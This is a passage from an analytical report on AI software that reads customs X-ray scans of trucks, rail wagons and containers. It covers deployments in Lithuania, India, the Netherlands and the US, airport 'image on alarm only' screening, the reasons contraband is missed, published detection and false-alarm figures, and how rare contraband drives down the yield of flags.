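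A score of 70 percent means a 70 percent chance of contraband only if seven in ten wagons with that score carry some, and customs can check this only by opening them. The percentages do not need to be accurate for ranking, as long as riskier wagons come first. But an analyst who reads an inaccurate score as a probability may rely on it too much or too little.

The workload varies with the political situation. Lithuanian customs expects around 1,000 images a day when all border posts are open. In 2025, when several road crossings to Russia and Belarus were closed, it X-rayed 101,728 road vehicles and 76,846 rail wagons, according to Lithuanian Customs' *2025 Annual Report*. This averages about 490 a day. The road vehicles included every loaded freight vehicle that entered the country across those borders, and the wagons were a little under half of those that entered. Analysts may therefore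 have more time per image now than they would if the closed crossings reopened, and their use of DIRVA in quiet years may not show how they would use it when the workload is heavier.

DIRVA took about two years to develop and introduce, and its users received a week of training. It cost about €2.2 million, including tax, warranty and maintenance, while GAO gives an average price of $4.3 million for a single American multi-energy portal in 2023, before installation. Software that lets the same staff handle more images is cheap compared with the scanners. DIRVA stores the algorithm's results and a record of what users did in each case. If that record includes which images analysts opened, and for how long, Lithuanian customs could check how far down the list analysts usually get.

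### India and the Netherlands: marking first

Indian customs scans only consignments that its targeting centre has selected as risky, so its software analyses a smaller, higher-risk set of images. Utpat, Dhamanikar and Vijayakumar (2026), officials of the board that runs Indian customs, describe the system in *Artificial intelligence-based X-ray image analytics solution*. A team of risk analysts and developers began work on it in 2022. They adapted open-source models and designed the system to handle images from any manufacturer's scanner.

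Four models analyse the images:

- The product classification model identifies the goods and proposes tariff codes for them.
- The heterogeneity model checks whether the load looks uniform, given the declared description. A container declared as one product should not look like a mixture.
- The object detection model locates particular objects. It uses YOLOv7, a widely used network that finds and labels objects in a single pass over the image.
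- The weight model looks for differences between the apparent weight of the load and what the density of the declared goods would suggest.

Officers receive the models' results along with each image, analyse the image, and label it "suspicious" or "not suspicious". This use of the software is marking, because a person reads every image the scanners produce. Their readings are not independent of the software, because officers see its results before they decide.

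The officials mention finding firecrackers in a consignment of "miscellaneous items", cosmetics among garments, and cigarettes in a load declared as air fresheners. In each case, the goods differed from the declaration, and a product classifier or a uniformity check should be good at finding that kind of discrepancy. We can learn less from these examples about how well the software finds small packages of drugs hidden in the structure of a container.

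Utpat and colleagues report better detection accuracy and a higher hit rate, but give no figures. They define the hit rate as the share of the models' predictions that lead officers to find an irregularity. This is the yield, which can rise along with the miss rate, as it did in the example of 1,000 loads when the threshold went up. India's officers may well be wasting fewer inspections than before, but we can't tell from the hit rate whether they are finding a larger share of the contraband.

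The officials are more specific about the difficulties. Images of some objects are hard to find, though they suggest developers can partly overcome this with threat image projection. The technology is expensive, the models have to fit existing systems, and both models and staff need training. Indian customs also wants its scanners to use the Unified File Format, the World Customs Organization's (WCO) common standard for scanner images and data, but the scanners still deliver images in other formats.

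Dutch customs turned to the software to inspect more cargo. In WCO News' *Dossier*, the administration explains that it joined the ACXIS project to increase its capacity to process images and so carry out more X-ray inspections. It says its 2014 enforcement strategy already aimed to do more in the same time. The administration later wanted an interface that would offer a choice between human, partly automated and fully automated reading. Its strategic plan for 2022 to 2025 gave priority to meeting internal and external requirements for fair, secure and robust use.

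### The United States: from marking towards clearing

CBP has bought scanners faster than it has found people to read their images. GAO visited all four field offices that had scanners ahead of the inspection booth in 2024, and officials at each said they did not always have enough staff to use the equipment fully. At one crossing, the additional officers needed to read images had not arrived, and some of the truck scanners stood idle during the visit. Equipment failures also kept scanners out of use.

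When a portal runs at its full rate of 50 trucks an hour, one officer has 72 seconds to read each image. At one minute per image, reading scans of all 111 million passenger and commercial vehicles that entered by land in fiscal 2024 would take about 1.9 million hours, the annual work of roughly 1,000 officers who do nothing else. CBP's fiscal 2021 plan for scanning all traffic relied on new technology to avoid hiring many more officers. The agency is also considering whether officers in regional command centres could read images from several crossings.

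In April 2023, the Department of Homeland Security (DHS), to which CBP belongs, told suppliers what it wanted in its *Non-Intrusive Inspection Integration (NII-I) Anomaly Detection Algorithm Statement of Work (SOW)*. For trucks, the document covers all four targets described in the previous section, and for passenger vehicles it covers all but the comparison with the declaration.

The department also described the "desired end state", a platform that supports "autonomous image analysis for low-risk trade and travel" and helps officers review high-risk and more complex images. Its aims included clearing low-risk shipments and reducing the number of officers needed for high-volume scanning. For low-risk traffic, this comes close to automatic clearing, although the department does not say whether an officer would still glance at the images. For high-risk traffic, the software would still mark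 images for officers to review. How a particular truck is handled would depend on how CBP defines "low-risk", and the agency has already had trouble defining risk elsewhere in the scanning programme. One of the programme's key performance targets, set in 2015, is to inspect all "high-risk" commercial vehicles and containers, but when GAO asked about it, officials could not say how the agency had originally intended to define the term.

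#### What the statement of work requires of an algorithm

DHS requires suppliers' algorithms to have a high true positive rate (the detection rate) "and/or" a high true negative rate (one minus the false-alarm rate), which would identify "clean" vehicles. DHS puts no number on "high", and the "and/or" lets an algorithm qualify on its true negative rate alone. This is a problem for clearing vehicles, because an algorithm that never flags anything has a perfect true negative rate but labels every smuggler's truck clean. To clear vehicles safely, CBP would need to know how much contraband is among the unflagged ones, which also depends on the detection rate and on how common contraband is.

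Section 10.2.1 of the statement details the requirements for algorithms. An algorithm must include ways to explain its output and must not be a "black box". It must produce a file with boxes around the anomalies, in a format that other systems can read. Suppliers should provide their training and validation logs and a confusion matrix for every model. A confusion matrix is a table of hits, misses, false alarms and correct clearances, like the one in the first section.

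The section sets no minimum detection rate or maximum false-alarm rate, so a supplier could meet these reporting requirements with a matrix that shows poor results. CBP could still reject the algorithm or set limits in individual tasks under the contract. The section also doesn't specify which images the supplier should test on, or whether the matrix should count vehicles or separate regions within an image, a choice that can greatly change the false-alarm rate.

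DHS suggests further measures, including intersection over union, which is the area shared by the software's box and the correct box, divided by the total area the two boxes cover. It is 1 when the boxes coincide and 0 when they do not overlap. This measure is useful for marking, since a badly placed box sends the officer to the wrong part of the image. The position hardly matters for automatic clearing, because even a misplaced box on a truck with contraband brings the image to an officer, whereas a truck with no box goes through without an officer looking at its image.

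#### Contracts, tests and a new request

In 2023 CBP awarded three contracts for algorithm development and one for independent review of systems and design. One of the suppliers was Pangiam, according to FedScoop's *CBP still working toward anomaly detection algorithms at the border*. CBP planned to give developers about one million images of trucks and cars. One of the first algorithms it had in mind would check whether a truck or trailer was empty. That would be a sensible starting point for automatic clearing, provided that the software also detects changes to the structure, because empty trailers vary much less than loaded ones and an officer gains little from studying them closely.

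The pilot was originally due to run from 2023 to 2024. In 2025 a CBP spokesperson told FedScoop that the agency was still working with suppliers to train the algorithms so that they could move from testing to "operational readiness". GAO reported in September 2025 that the wider integration programme was also in its early stages. Officers needed different software to view images from each manufacturer's scanners, and the stand-alone systems could not attach an officer's decision to a scan. CBP wants a common viewer that shows images from all its large scanners on one terminal. Without a viewer like this, software can rank the images from one lane, but officers cannot easily work through a single list for a whole crossing.

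On 30 April 2026 CBP again asked industry for information about image-analysis tools. According to MeriTalk, the agency said that the volume of scans was outgrowing what people could analyse. It wanted software that would highlight areas of interest and assign risk scores to support officers' review. The request describes a "human-in-the-loop" model in which front-line staff remain the most important asset. This is compatible with the end state of 2023, although it sounds more cautious, because an officer who decides what to do about every flagged truck is "in the loop" even if nobody reads the images of unflagged trucks. A request for information also does not commit the agency to anything, so it is weak evidence of a change in policy.

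American plans for the software now extend to enforcing tariffs. Curtis, in *Trump admin deploys AI to crack down on China-linked tariff dodging*, reports on a White House plan for a "detective border" to stop Chinese goods from avoiding tariffs by passing through third countries. Among other checks, it would use X-ray images at ports to find containers whose contents do not match the declaration. The images could reveal a false description of the goods but would seldom reveal a false country of origin, since a container of Chinese shoes looks much like a container of Vietnamese ones. To detect false origins, the plan depends on other data, such as routing histories and the supposed producer's capacity to make the goods.

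### Airports: image on alarm only

Airport security has developed a formal way to clear bags automatically, called "image on alarm only" screening, in which screeners see a bag's image only if the software has flagged it. Bielby (2026) describes one such product, made by Smiths Detection, that flags defined prohibited items in cabin baggage.

In Europe the software first goes through laboratory tests. *Common Evaluation Process (CEP) of security equipment* explains the procedure, which the member states of the European Civil Aviation Conference (ECAC) set up. Test centres in several countries use common methods to measure equipment against ECAC and EU performance standards. ECAC publishes a list of the equipment that passes, and the European Commission has treated the evaluation as a precondition for EU approval since 2020. ECAC states that its evaluation is neither an approval nor a certification,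 though trade reports, including Bielby's, call the result "ECAC certification". Approval and certification remain the responsibility of each country's aviation security authority. The Smiths product had already received national approvals in the Netherlands and Germany.

A pass applies only to the configuration that the laboratory tested. ECAC (2026) lists only two developers, SeeTrue and Smiths Detection, whose software for prohibited items met its Standard 1 by 28 July 2026. Each entry specifies the scanner models, the software version, the operating procedure and the part numbers of the trays that hold the bags. The list also marks configuration changes that ECAC's management group has accepted as not affecting detection. It does not give detection or false-alarm rates, so the public cannot tell from it how many prohibited items a product misses.

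Customs services could copy some parts of this procedure more easily than others. Testing software before it clears anything and keeping a record of the tested version don't require a particular kind of scanner. But keeping that record would conflict with how customs services want to develop their software. DHS asked for a "continually learning and improving system" to keep up with changes in smugglers' methods. Each retraining produces a different model from the one that passed the test, so the customs service would have to test again or show that the change had not made detection worse.

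The performance standard would be harder to transfer. Airport software looks for a defined list of items in cabin bags, usually in three-dimensional images. Customs software analyzes flat images of loads about a thousand times larger, and many of the goods it looks for are illegal only because they are misdeclared. ECAC lists no equipment category for scanners of whole containers or trucks. To follow the airports' example, a customs service would have to decide which kinds of contraband the software must detect, in what quantities and behind how much cargo, and then pack enough test loads to measure how well it detects them.

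## Why contraband is missed

Contraband can get past the software for four reasons, each of which calls for a different remedy. The scan may contain too little trace of the goods. The trace may be clear but unlike anything the model learned to recognise. The model may respond to the goods but score them below the threshold. Finally, the image may be faulty or belong to a different vehicle.

| Reason for the miss | Would a lower threshold help? | Would more training images help? | Other remedies |
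|---|---|---|---|
| Too little signal in the scan | Hardly, because chance variation elsewhere scores as high | No | Another view or energy, dogs, physical inspection |
| An object the model never learned | Rarely | Yes, if anyone can supply them | A different type of software, an officer reading the image |
| A score below the threshold | Yes, at the price of more false alarms | Often | A clearer image |
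| A faulty image or the wrong vehicle | No | No | Scanning again, checking the vehicle number |

When officers seize contraband that the software did not flag, the customs service can often work out why. Staff first check that the image is usable and shows the right vehicle. Then they look at where the goods were. If they see nothing even though they know where to look, the scan probably held too little signal. If the goods are visible, staff can use their score to see how close the software came to flagging them. These reasons overlap because a faint trace also tends to get a low score.

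### Too little signal in the scan

Suppose the cargo along one line through a container has an exponent of c in the attenuation formula, and a hidden object adds a. The beam that reaches the detector is then:

I = I₀ · e^(−c) · e^(−a)

The object removes a fraction 1 − e^(−a) of the beam that would otherwise arrive. The cargo's exponent does not appear in that fraction, so an object with an exponent of 0.1 removes 9.5 percent, whatever lies in front of it. (In a real beam the fraction shifts a little, because cargo filters out some energies more than others.)

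As the beam weakens, noise becomes larger relative to the signal. X-rays arrive as separate photons, and the number that hits a pixel varies by chance. If the average is N photons, the typical variation is √N, or 1/√N of the signal. The following example uses an invented figure of 10,000 photons per pixel for the unobstructed beam, and the object removes 9.5 percent in every row.

| Exponent of the cargo | Photons without the object | Photons the object removes | Typical chance variation | Object's effect divided by the variation |
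|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10,000 | 952 | 100 | 9.5 |
| 2 | 1,353 | 129 | 37 | 3.5 |
| 4 | 183 | 17 | 14 | 1.3 |
| 6 | 25 | 2.4 | 5 | 0.5 |

In the last row, the object changes the pixel by half as much as random noise does. The UCL software takes the logarithm of the image, which gives the object the same contrast of 0.1 in every row, but the noise then rises from 0.01 in the first row to 0.2 in the last.

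Larger objects are easier to find, because averaging over n pixels reduces the noise by a factor of √n. In their paper on small metallic threats, Jaccard and colleagues describe the hardest cases as covering fewer than 50 pixels, in images of more than 2 million. Averaging over 50 pixels would raise the ratio in the last row from 0.5 to about 3.3. But if the whole container were that dense, its image would have almost 44,000 patches of that size, and roughly 18 of them would look at least as dark as the patch with the object by chance alone. A threshold low enough to flag the object would flag those patches too.

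A stronger source or a slower scan reduces this noise by supplying more photons, but it doesn't reduce clutter, the real variation in the cargo. The object in the last row of the table looks like 1.7 percent more of the ordinary cargo, however many photons the detector counts. Scanning at two energies helps somewhat, because the ratio between the two measurements depends on the chemical elements in the beam's path. Lalor and Danagoulian (2024), in *Atomic number estimation of dual energy cargo radiographs*, describe the result as only a "rough elemental analysis", and Chandran warns that a scan may not identify the chemical composition of a dense mixed load.

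How strongly an object absorbs X-rays also affects detection in baggage screening. In *Illicit object detection in X-ray imaging using deep learning techniques*, Cani, Diou and colleagues (2025) compared ten detectors on scans of bags and packages. All ten generally did better on dense objects such as knives and scissors than on weakly absorbing ones such as drink cartons and liquids in plastic bottles.

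### Objects the model never learned

A detector for cars cannot flag cigarettes, but a detector can also miss items in the classes it was trained on. Small metallic threats come from many manufacturers, can lie at any angle and resemble legitimate metal goods. The UCL researchers had about 700 images of them in total, across all types, models and poses. The network can recognise a threat of a new model if it looks enough like those in the images, but nobody can tell from the training data how similar it must be. In *Ensemble Learning via Graph Inference Cliques*, a summary of research at the American government laboratory Sandia, Blanchard calls blind spots inevitable in any computer vision model.

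Mislabelled training images can also teach a model that contraband is normal. SIXray, a public collection of over a million baggage scans from subway stations, originally had 8,929 images labelled as containing prohibited items. Other researchers later checked the remaining images, which were supposed to contain none, and found prohibited items in another 2,578, according to Cani and colleagues. More than a fifth of the images with prohibited items had therefore been mislabelled. Such errors are more likely in customs images, because officers never open most containers.

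Alotaibi and Nasrabadi found that their model, which flags departures from normal loads, missed anomalies mainly when they were small, partly covered or similar in appearance to normal cargo.

### Scores below the threshold

For small metallic threats, the UCL researchers chose the threshold at which the network detected 90 percent of the test containers with a threat. They therefore set the 10 percent miss rate themselves and measured the resulting false-alarm rate, which was 6 percent. The network gave the missed containers lower scores than some harmless ones.

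A threshold also works as intended only on images similar to those used to set it. If a new scanner produces slightly fainter images and all scores fall a little, more contraband will score below the threshold and be missed. The false-alarm rate will also fall, so officers may mistake the change for an improvement.

Changing the model can also shift the balance between misses and false alarms. Alotaibi and Nasrabadi replaced the first part of their basic model with a larger network. The share of flagged patches that contained an anomaly rose from 64 to 70 percent, but the detection rate fell from 63 to 61 percent. A customs service that compared the two versions only by yield would have chosen the new one, even though it missed more anomalies.

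### Faulty images and wrong vehicles

Scanner faults can leave information out of the image the model analyzes. When the X-ray source misfires or a detector fails, the image has black stripes. The UCL software removes the stripes but can't restore what the scanner didn't record. A system such as Lithuania's DIRVA can prompt another scan. Borderline images are harder to handle because each extra scan delays a truck or train, but an image that passes the quality check can still be too noisy where the contraband is.

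Contraband can also be missed when a clear image is matched to the wrong vehicle. If the software correctly flags contraband in the image, officers search the wrong wagon, but the software's statistics still count a hit. The software also checks the image against the wrong load's declaration. DIRVA reads wagon numbers automatically. This avoids the mistakes of manual matching, but the system can misread numbers. Laboratory tests of detectors don't measure these errors because researchers know which load each test image shows, so the miss rates they publish leave out misses caused by mismatches.

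### What the published tests found

The best-known result for cargo comes from UCL's 2016 car detector, which flagged every image with a car and raised a false alarm on 1 in 454 images without one, or 0.2 percent. Jaccard and colleagues used scans of real cars in real containers, including cars partly or completely covered by other goods, so the test did not depend on projection. But they had only 79 images with cars. Even if all 79 were independent test cases, a perfect score would be compatible with a true miss rate of almost 4 percent, at the 95 percent confidence level. Cars are also easy to detect compared with other contraband. The average car covered an area equal to about a sixth of the image of a 40-foot container, while a small metallic threat typically covers a thousandth.

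For those smaller targets, the test set held about 12,500 containers with a projected threat and as many without. At the 90 percent detection rate, the best network raised false alarms on 6 percent of the innocent containers, compared with 72 percent or more for older methods that rely on hand-designed features and at least 85 percent for a network trained on everyday photographs. Much of the improvement came from taking the logarithm of the images, which cut one version's false-alarm rate from 47 percent to 9 percent. A later network, which also used material information from scans at two energies, detected 95 percent of containers with a single threat and raised false alarms on 0.4 percent of innocent ones.

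Checking whether a container is empty is a simpler task. Jaccard and colleagues cite a program that correctly classified 99.3 percent of loaded containers and misclassified 0.7 percent of empty ones as loaded. When its developers inserted synthetic objects, each equivalent to one litre of water, into images of empty containers, the program missed 10 percent of them even though there was no cargo to hide them, with a false alarm rate of 0.5 percent.

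Software that compares images with declarations has had weaker results. The early method based on counts of pixel brightness confirmed the correct tariff category for 48 percent of images, with a false-alarm rate of 5 percent. Another program, which chose among 22 types of cargo, was right for 51 percent of images. Both methods are old, and newer networks probably do better.

The highest figure in recent work is the 98 percent that Orange reports for the Tufts University model. Orange describes it both as an accuracy score and as how often the model correctly spots items that should not be there, which are different measures. Accuracy is the share of all images that a program classifies correctly, so if 2 percent of images contained an anomaly, a program that never flagged anything would also be 98 percent accurate. Orange does not give a false-alarm rate or the number of seizures. It says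 that some of the datasets were real, but real cargo scans do not necessarily show actual smuggling.

Alotaibi and Nasrabadi (2026) report much poorer results in more detail. Their best model missed 2,583 of 11,263 patches with an anomaly, or 23 percent, and flagged 4,415 of 12,000 normal patches, or 37 percent. Their overall measure was the AUC, the probability that a randomly chosen patch with an anomaly scores higher than a randomly chosen normal one. Guessing gives an AUC of 0.5, and a perfect model gives 1. The improved training raised theirs from 0.72 to 0.75. As McEldowney notes, the dataset's anomalies are synthetic, so none came from a seizure.

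| Test | Contraband or stand-in | Detection rate | False-alarm rate | Known real seizures |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| UCL car detector, 2016 | 79 images of real cars, for training and testing together | 100% | 0.2% | None identified |
| UCL small metallic threats, 2016 | About 12,500 images with projected threats | 90% | 6% | 0 |
| Empty-container check | Synthetic objects in images of empty containers | 90% | 0.5% | 0 |
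| Tufts model, 2025 | Anomalies in real and synthetic datasets | 98%, perhaps accuracy | Not given | Not given |
| Alotaibi and Nasrabadi, 2026 | 11,263 patches with synthetic anomalies | 77% | 37% | 0 |

The rows can't be ranked against each other because the targets range from a whole car to a faint patch, and because Alotaibi and Nasrabadi counted patches while the UCL group counted containers. None of these tests reports a detection rate for contraband seized from smugglers.

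The comparison by Cani and colleagues, from July 2025, is the broadest recent test of X-ray detectors, but all six of its datasets show bags or packages rather than cargo containers. It uses mAP50, which is a stricter measure because the software has to place a box around each object. A box is correct if its intersection over union with the true box (the area they share divided by the total area they cover) is at least 0.5. Researchers gradually lower the confidence threshold for counting a box and record what share of the boxes are correct at each detection rate. They average these shares for each type of object, then average across all types. A value of 0.9 is good, but it does not mean that the detector finds 90 percent of the objects.

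| Dataset | Source of the images | Best mAP50 of the ten detectors |
|---|---|---|
| OPIXray | Bags that airport inspectors packed as simulations | 0.93 |
| SIXray | Subway stations | 0.91 |
| PIDray | Airport, subway and railway checkpoints | 0.90 |
| HiXray | An airport, mostly everyday objects | 0.86 |
| CLCXray | Subway scans and specially packed bags | 0.77 |
| EDS | Specially packed parcels on three different scanners | 0.65 |

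No detector was best on every dataset. Three detectors added components designed for X-ray images to a general-purpose detector, and all three did worse on every dataset than that detector alone. Earlier papers had presented these components as improvements, but had tested them with older detectors. Cani and colleagues do not report how many of the objects were confiscated from passengers. Some of the datasets come from working checkpoints, which is an advantage over cargo research, but the results do not directly show how well the detectors would work on containers.

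### Why the figures may not carry over to a port

Testing with projected threats has the same limits as training with them, because the threats vary little and no smuggler chose where to put them. If the UCL group divided its 700 object pictures in the same proportion as its cargo images, all 12,500 test threats came from about 175 pictures.

Similar images in the training and test sets can also make results look too good. Suppose an importer ships 40 containers of the same tyres in a month, and researchers randomly assign about 30 of the images to training and 10 to testing. No image appears twice, but the network has trained on cargo nearly identical to the test cargo, so its false-alarm rate on those ten containers will be lower than on a new importer's goods. The UCL researchers sampled at random from several weeks of traffic, so their results could have this problem. Threat images can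 have it too, because two pictures of one object from different angles count as separate images. Alotaibi and Nasrabadi reduced the repetition in their data by keeping only one normal patch per image, but 40 similar containers would still produce 40 similar patches. Researchers could avoid the problem by dividing the data by importer, port or month and, for threats, by physical object.

#### New scanners

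All images of ordinary cargo in the two UCL tests came from one scanner model, a Rapiscan rail scanner with a 6-megavolt source, so the tests could not show how well the software would work with another manufacturer's machine. One of the four researchers worked for Rapiscan.

Experiments on how detectors perform when the scanner changes come from baggage screening and medicine. The EDS dataset contains scans of specially packed parcels from three machines, whose images differ in colour, depth and texture, partly because of wear. Researchers train a detector on images from one machine and test it on images from another, which gives six combinations. YOLOv8, a widely used detector, averaged an mAP50 of 0.55 on this task and 0.85 on the other five datasets. The detector that did best on EDS scored 0.65 there and 0.86 on the others. Part of the gap may come from differences in the objects and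 packing, so these figures do not isolate the effect of the scanner. However, *ALDI-ray* (2025), which focuses on EDS, attributes a significant loss of performance to the differences between the dataset's three subsets.

The medical evidence isolates the effect better because the task stays the same. For *The Impact of Scanner Domain Shift on Deep Learning Performance* (2024), researchers trained networks on images from one manufacturer's scanners, tested them on images from that manufacturer and others, and averaged ten runs. For chest X-rays, the AUC of one network fell from 0.92 to 0.80 on other manufacturers' machines, which means the share of pairs in which a healthy image outscored a diseased one rose from 8 to 20 percent. When the training images came from a different manufacturer, the AUC fell only from 0.90 to 0.88. Because the loss varies, a customs service can't assume a standard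 drop in accuracy for a new scanner and has to measure it on its own machines. Cargo scanners also vary more than hospital equipment in beam energy and geometry.

#### New routes and new methods

Goods and trade routes change even at a port that keeps the same scanner, and Chandran's design assumes that they do so continuously. Software that looks for departures from normal loads will flag the first shipments of a new product as anomalies. If the port raises the threshold to stop these false alarms, it will miss more contraband in other cargo. Software that detects known objects can make errors on a new route because unfamiliar goods may resemble those objects or cover them in ways that were not in its training data.

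Smugglers can also abandon methods that lead to seizures, but a test set stays fixed. The software may therefore keep detecting the old methods in tests while its detection rate at the border falls. A method that nobody has discovered leaves no labelled images, so it is missing from both the training data and the test set.

### Can projection and retraining close the gap?

Developers reply that they can produce the missing variety themselves. *Threat Image Projection (TIP) into X-ray images of cargo containers*, the UCL study, found no significant difference between real and projected threat images. The UCL group also varies the position, size, rotation and noise of the inserted objects so that a network does not depend on one exact appearance. If projected images are equivalent to real ones, developers can make training images of any object they can scan, in any cargo, without waiting for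 a seizure.

A direct test gave a less encouraging result. *Synthetic threat injection using digital twin informed augmentation*, a 2022 Sandia paper by Krofcheck, John and colleagues, reports an experiment with 387 scans of tractor-trailers from a multi-energy portal. Experimenters had placed real target objects in some of the trailers. One target was a simple metal object, and the other was more complex and combined metal with organic material. The researchers trained six detectors on 90 percent of the scans, then trained them again after doubling the number of targets by projection. They tested both versions on the same scans, which contained no projected objects.

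Projection did not improve average precision, which fell from 0.77 to 0.74 for the simple target and from 0.90 to 0.83 for the complex one. Neither change was statistically significant, and the researchers called the added images "largely non-effective, if not slightly detrimental".

This is weak evidence against projection in general. The test set had only about 39 scans, none from a seizure, and all the targets were of the same two kinds as in training. The detectors had also already learned from real examples in real trailers, so the experiment did not test whether projection can replace such examples when a developer has none. Krofcheck and colleagues point out that earlier studies used datasets 100 to 1,000 times larger. They also suspect that projection may have made the detectors better at finding targets in unexpected places, which they did not test. Still, the result shows that adding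 projected images does not necessarily reduce misses, even when those images statistically match real ones.

One possible reason is that an object's apparent size depends on its position. The beam fans out from its source, so an object near the source casts a larger shadow than the same object near the detectors. Krofcheck and colleagues built a three-dimensional model of the portal in a game engine and found that distance from the source changed the shadow's size more than rotation did. Randomly varying an object's size in training images gives detection software a range of sizes to learn from, but some will be impossible at the place where the object appears. The researchers propose using the model to calculate the correct size for each position, though they had not yet trained detection software that way.

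Software that looks for departures from the norm may work less well if the artificial anomalies used to train it don't closely resemble real ones. In *Self-Supervised Out-of-Distribution Detection and Localization with Natural Synthetic Anomalies (NSA)*, Schlüter, Tan and colleagues (2021) blend patches from one image smoothly into another, because the cruder insertions of earlier methods looked less like natural irregularities. The Tufts model's success with unfamiliar anomalies supports the developers' case, but it does not show that the model can detect goods that a smuggler has tried to make inconspicuous.

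Despite these doubts, DHS still treats synthetic images as an answer to the shortage of data. Bielby (2026), in *Cignal and DHS S&T provide dataset of synthetic baggage imagery*, reports that DHS released 250 synthetic images of carry-on bags to developers in August 2026. The set is useful to developers who can't get real scans, but it is small and contains no cargo images.

The other part of the reply, retraining on images from the new scanner or route, has better support. *ALDI-ray* adapted a detector to EDS using labelled images from the old machine and unlabelled images from the new one. The adapted detector beat one trained only on the old machine's images. A customs service could do something similar soon after installing a scanner, since unlabelled images accumulate with every truck. This kind of adaptation can correct for differences in how the same objects look, but it cannot teach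 the model an object that appears in nobody's labelled images or recover a signal that the scanner did not record.

A customs service could measure how much projection and retraining help by training a model on images from some ports and testing it on another port's scanner, using seizures from later months that the developers have never seen. The test would also need to include seizures that began with a tip or a dog's alert, because those that began with an anomaly in the image involve only contraband that was visible in the scan.

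## False alarms when contraband is rare

Yield, the share of flagged loads that carry contraband, is low when contraband is rare. It depends on the prevalence p, the detection rate d and the false-alarm rate f. The software correctly flags a share p·d of all scanned loads and wrongly flags a share (1 − p)·f. Hence:

yield = p·d / (p·d + (1 − p)·f)

### One million containers

Suppose a customs service scans a million containers and 1 in 10,000 carries contraband. Suppose also that its software matches the rates from UCL's test on small metallic threats, which were 90 percent detection and 6 percent false alarms.

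| | Contraband | No contraband | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flagged | 90 | 59,994 | 60,084 |
| Let pass | 10 | 939,906 | 939,916 |
| Total | 100 | 999,900 | 1,000,000 |

Of the 60,084 flagged containers, 90 contain contraband, or about 0.15 percent. A team that opened 100 of them a day would find contraband about once a week and need 20 months to finish.

The flags are still informative. Among all containers, one has contraband for every 9,999 without it, while among flagged containers, one does for every 667 without it. A flag therefore improves the odds by a factor of 15, which is d divided by f and is the same at any prevalence. But because contraband is so rare, a flagged container is still unlikely to contain any.

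To reach a yield of 10 percent, the software could raise only nine false alarms for each of its 90 finds, or 810 in all. That is a false-alarm rate of 0.08 percent, about one seventy-fourth of the rate in the UCL test. Better detection would hardly help, because catching all 100 loads of contraband would raise the yield to only 0.17 percent if the false-alarm rate stayed at 6 percent.

UCL's later network, with 95 percent detection and 0.4 percent false alarms, would find 95 loads and raise about 4,000 false alarms, so only 2.3 percent of its alarms would be correct. It also detects only one kind of contraband. A customs service that ran ten such detectors, each for a different kind, would flag almost 4 percent of containers without contraband if the detectors' errors were independent.

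Accuracy is a misleading measure when contraband is rare. A program that cleared every container would be 99.99 percent accurate but find nothing, while the software in the table is 94 percent accurate and finds 90 loads. Software is more accurate than the program that clears everything only if it has more finds than false alarms, which means a yield above 50 percent.

### What American referrals led to

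CBP made roughly one seizure for every 500 referrals from its scanning portals ahead of the inspection booth. The ratio differed between passenger and commercial vehicles, according to GAO figures. Officers read the scans and made the referrals, so these figures don't measure how well software performs.

| Vehicles | Referrals after these scans, fiscal 2024 | Seizures involving the portals, May 2024 to May 2025 | Referrals per seizure |
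|---|---|---|---|
| Passenger | Almost 28,000 | 48 | About 580 |
| Commercial | Over 15,000 | 34 | About 440 |

These ratios correspond to yields of roughly 0.2 percent. The similarity to the result for the million containers is a coincidence, because the prevalence in that example was invented.

The two periods overlap by only about five months, and CBP was installing more portals throughout. A referral can also be worthwhile without a seizure, for example if officers find a hidden person or correct a declaration. Officers usually try other checks before unloading a truck, so 440 referrals would lead to fewer than 440 unloaded trucks.

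The number of seizures also doesn't show how much was found. The 34 seizures from commercial vehicles included more than 9,400 kilograms of drugs, and the 48 from passenger vehicles more than 1,100. That is about 0.6 kilograms per referral for commercial vehicles and 0.04 for passenger vehicles, a far wider gap than the one between their yields.

Officers refer few of the vehicles whose images they read. GAO's traffic figures imply that about 76 million passenger vehicles crossed the southwest border in fiscal 2024 and that CBP scanned some 6 million of them. The 28,000 referrals were roughly 0.5 percent of those scans, or slightly more excluding scans in secondary inspection. Software with a 6 percent false-alarm rate would have flagged about 370,000 vehicles. CBP could use such software to mark images for officers, but it could not refer every vehicle the software flagged.

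### How often innocent cargo resembles a nuclear threat

*Analysis of the Frequency and Detectability of Objects Resembling Nuclear/Radiological Threats* (Henderson, 2019), a study of nuclear smuggling, measured how many false alarms an automatic rule would raise in real traffic. It examined 122,500 scan images of containers that arrived by rail at a European port. The port was Rotterdam, according to Henderson's workshop slides, *Analysis of Radiographic Images to Improve Radiological/Nuclear Threat Detection in Commercial Cargo* (2019). About a fifth of the containers were empty.

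Henderson simulated how nuclear weapons, nuclear material and shielded radioactive sources would appear in a scan. For each real image, a program calculated the thickness of steel that would weaken the beam as much as the cargo did. It then measured the largest connected region above a set thickness. If that region was at least as big as a simulated threat, the container counted as resembling the threat.

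He assumed that none of the containers held a nuclear threat, so he counted every resemblance as a false alarm. That assumption is reasonable for nuclear weapons, but it would not be for cocaine or cigarettes, which some of the unopened containers probably held.

Henderson found that innocent cargo resembled large threats, such as an assembled weapon, in roughly 1 to 2.5 percent of images, which he summarizes as a false-alarm rate of about 2 percent or less. Innocent cargo resembled small samples of nuclear material in most images, so size and density alone are not enough to identify these samples. He therefore proposes combining scans with radiation detectors, which respond to different properties.

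The false alarm rate depends heavily on which containers are scanned and what they carry. For one simulated object, the program would have raised false alarms on about 15 percent of 20-foot containers but only 1 percent of 40-foot ones. The smaller containers may carry almost as much weight in half the space, so their cargo is often denser. Henderson warns that a port near a mine, with many containers full of ore, might have too many false alarms to use the method.

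Some of the false alarms came from parts of the container frame that the software had failed to crop out. Ignoring these could bring the false alarm rate for larger threats below 1 percent without raising the threshold. However, Henderson excluded about 3 percent of the available images because they had the wrong dimensions or other faults. A port has to deal with those containers too, and having officers check each one would add more work than the false alarms.

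### How inspection capacity sets the threshold

Henderson judged his results against 2 percent because cargo security schemes have usually tried to flag no more than that, to keep containers moving. When contraband is rare, nearly all flags are false alarms, so the highest false-alarm rate a port can handle is roughly the number of containers it can inspect divided by the number it scans. A port that scans a million containers a year and can inspect 20,000 can handle a false-alarm rate of about 2 percent.

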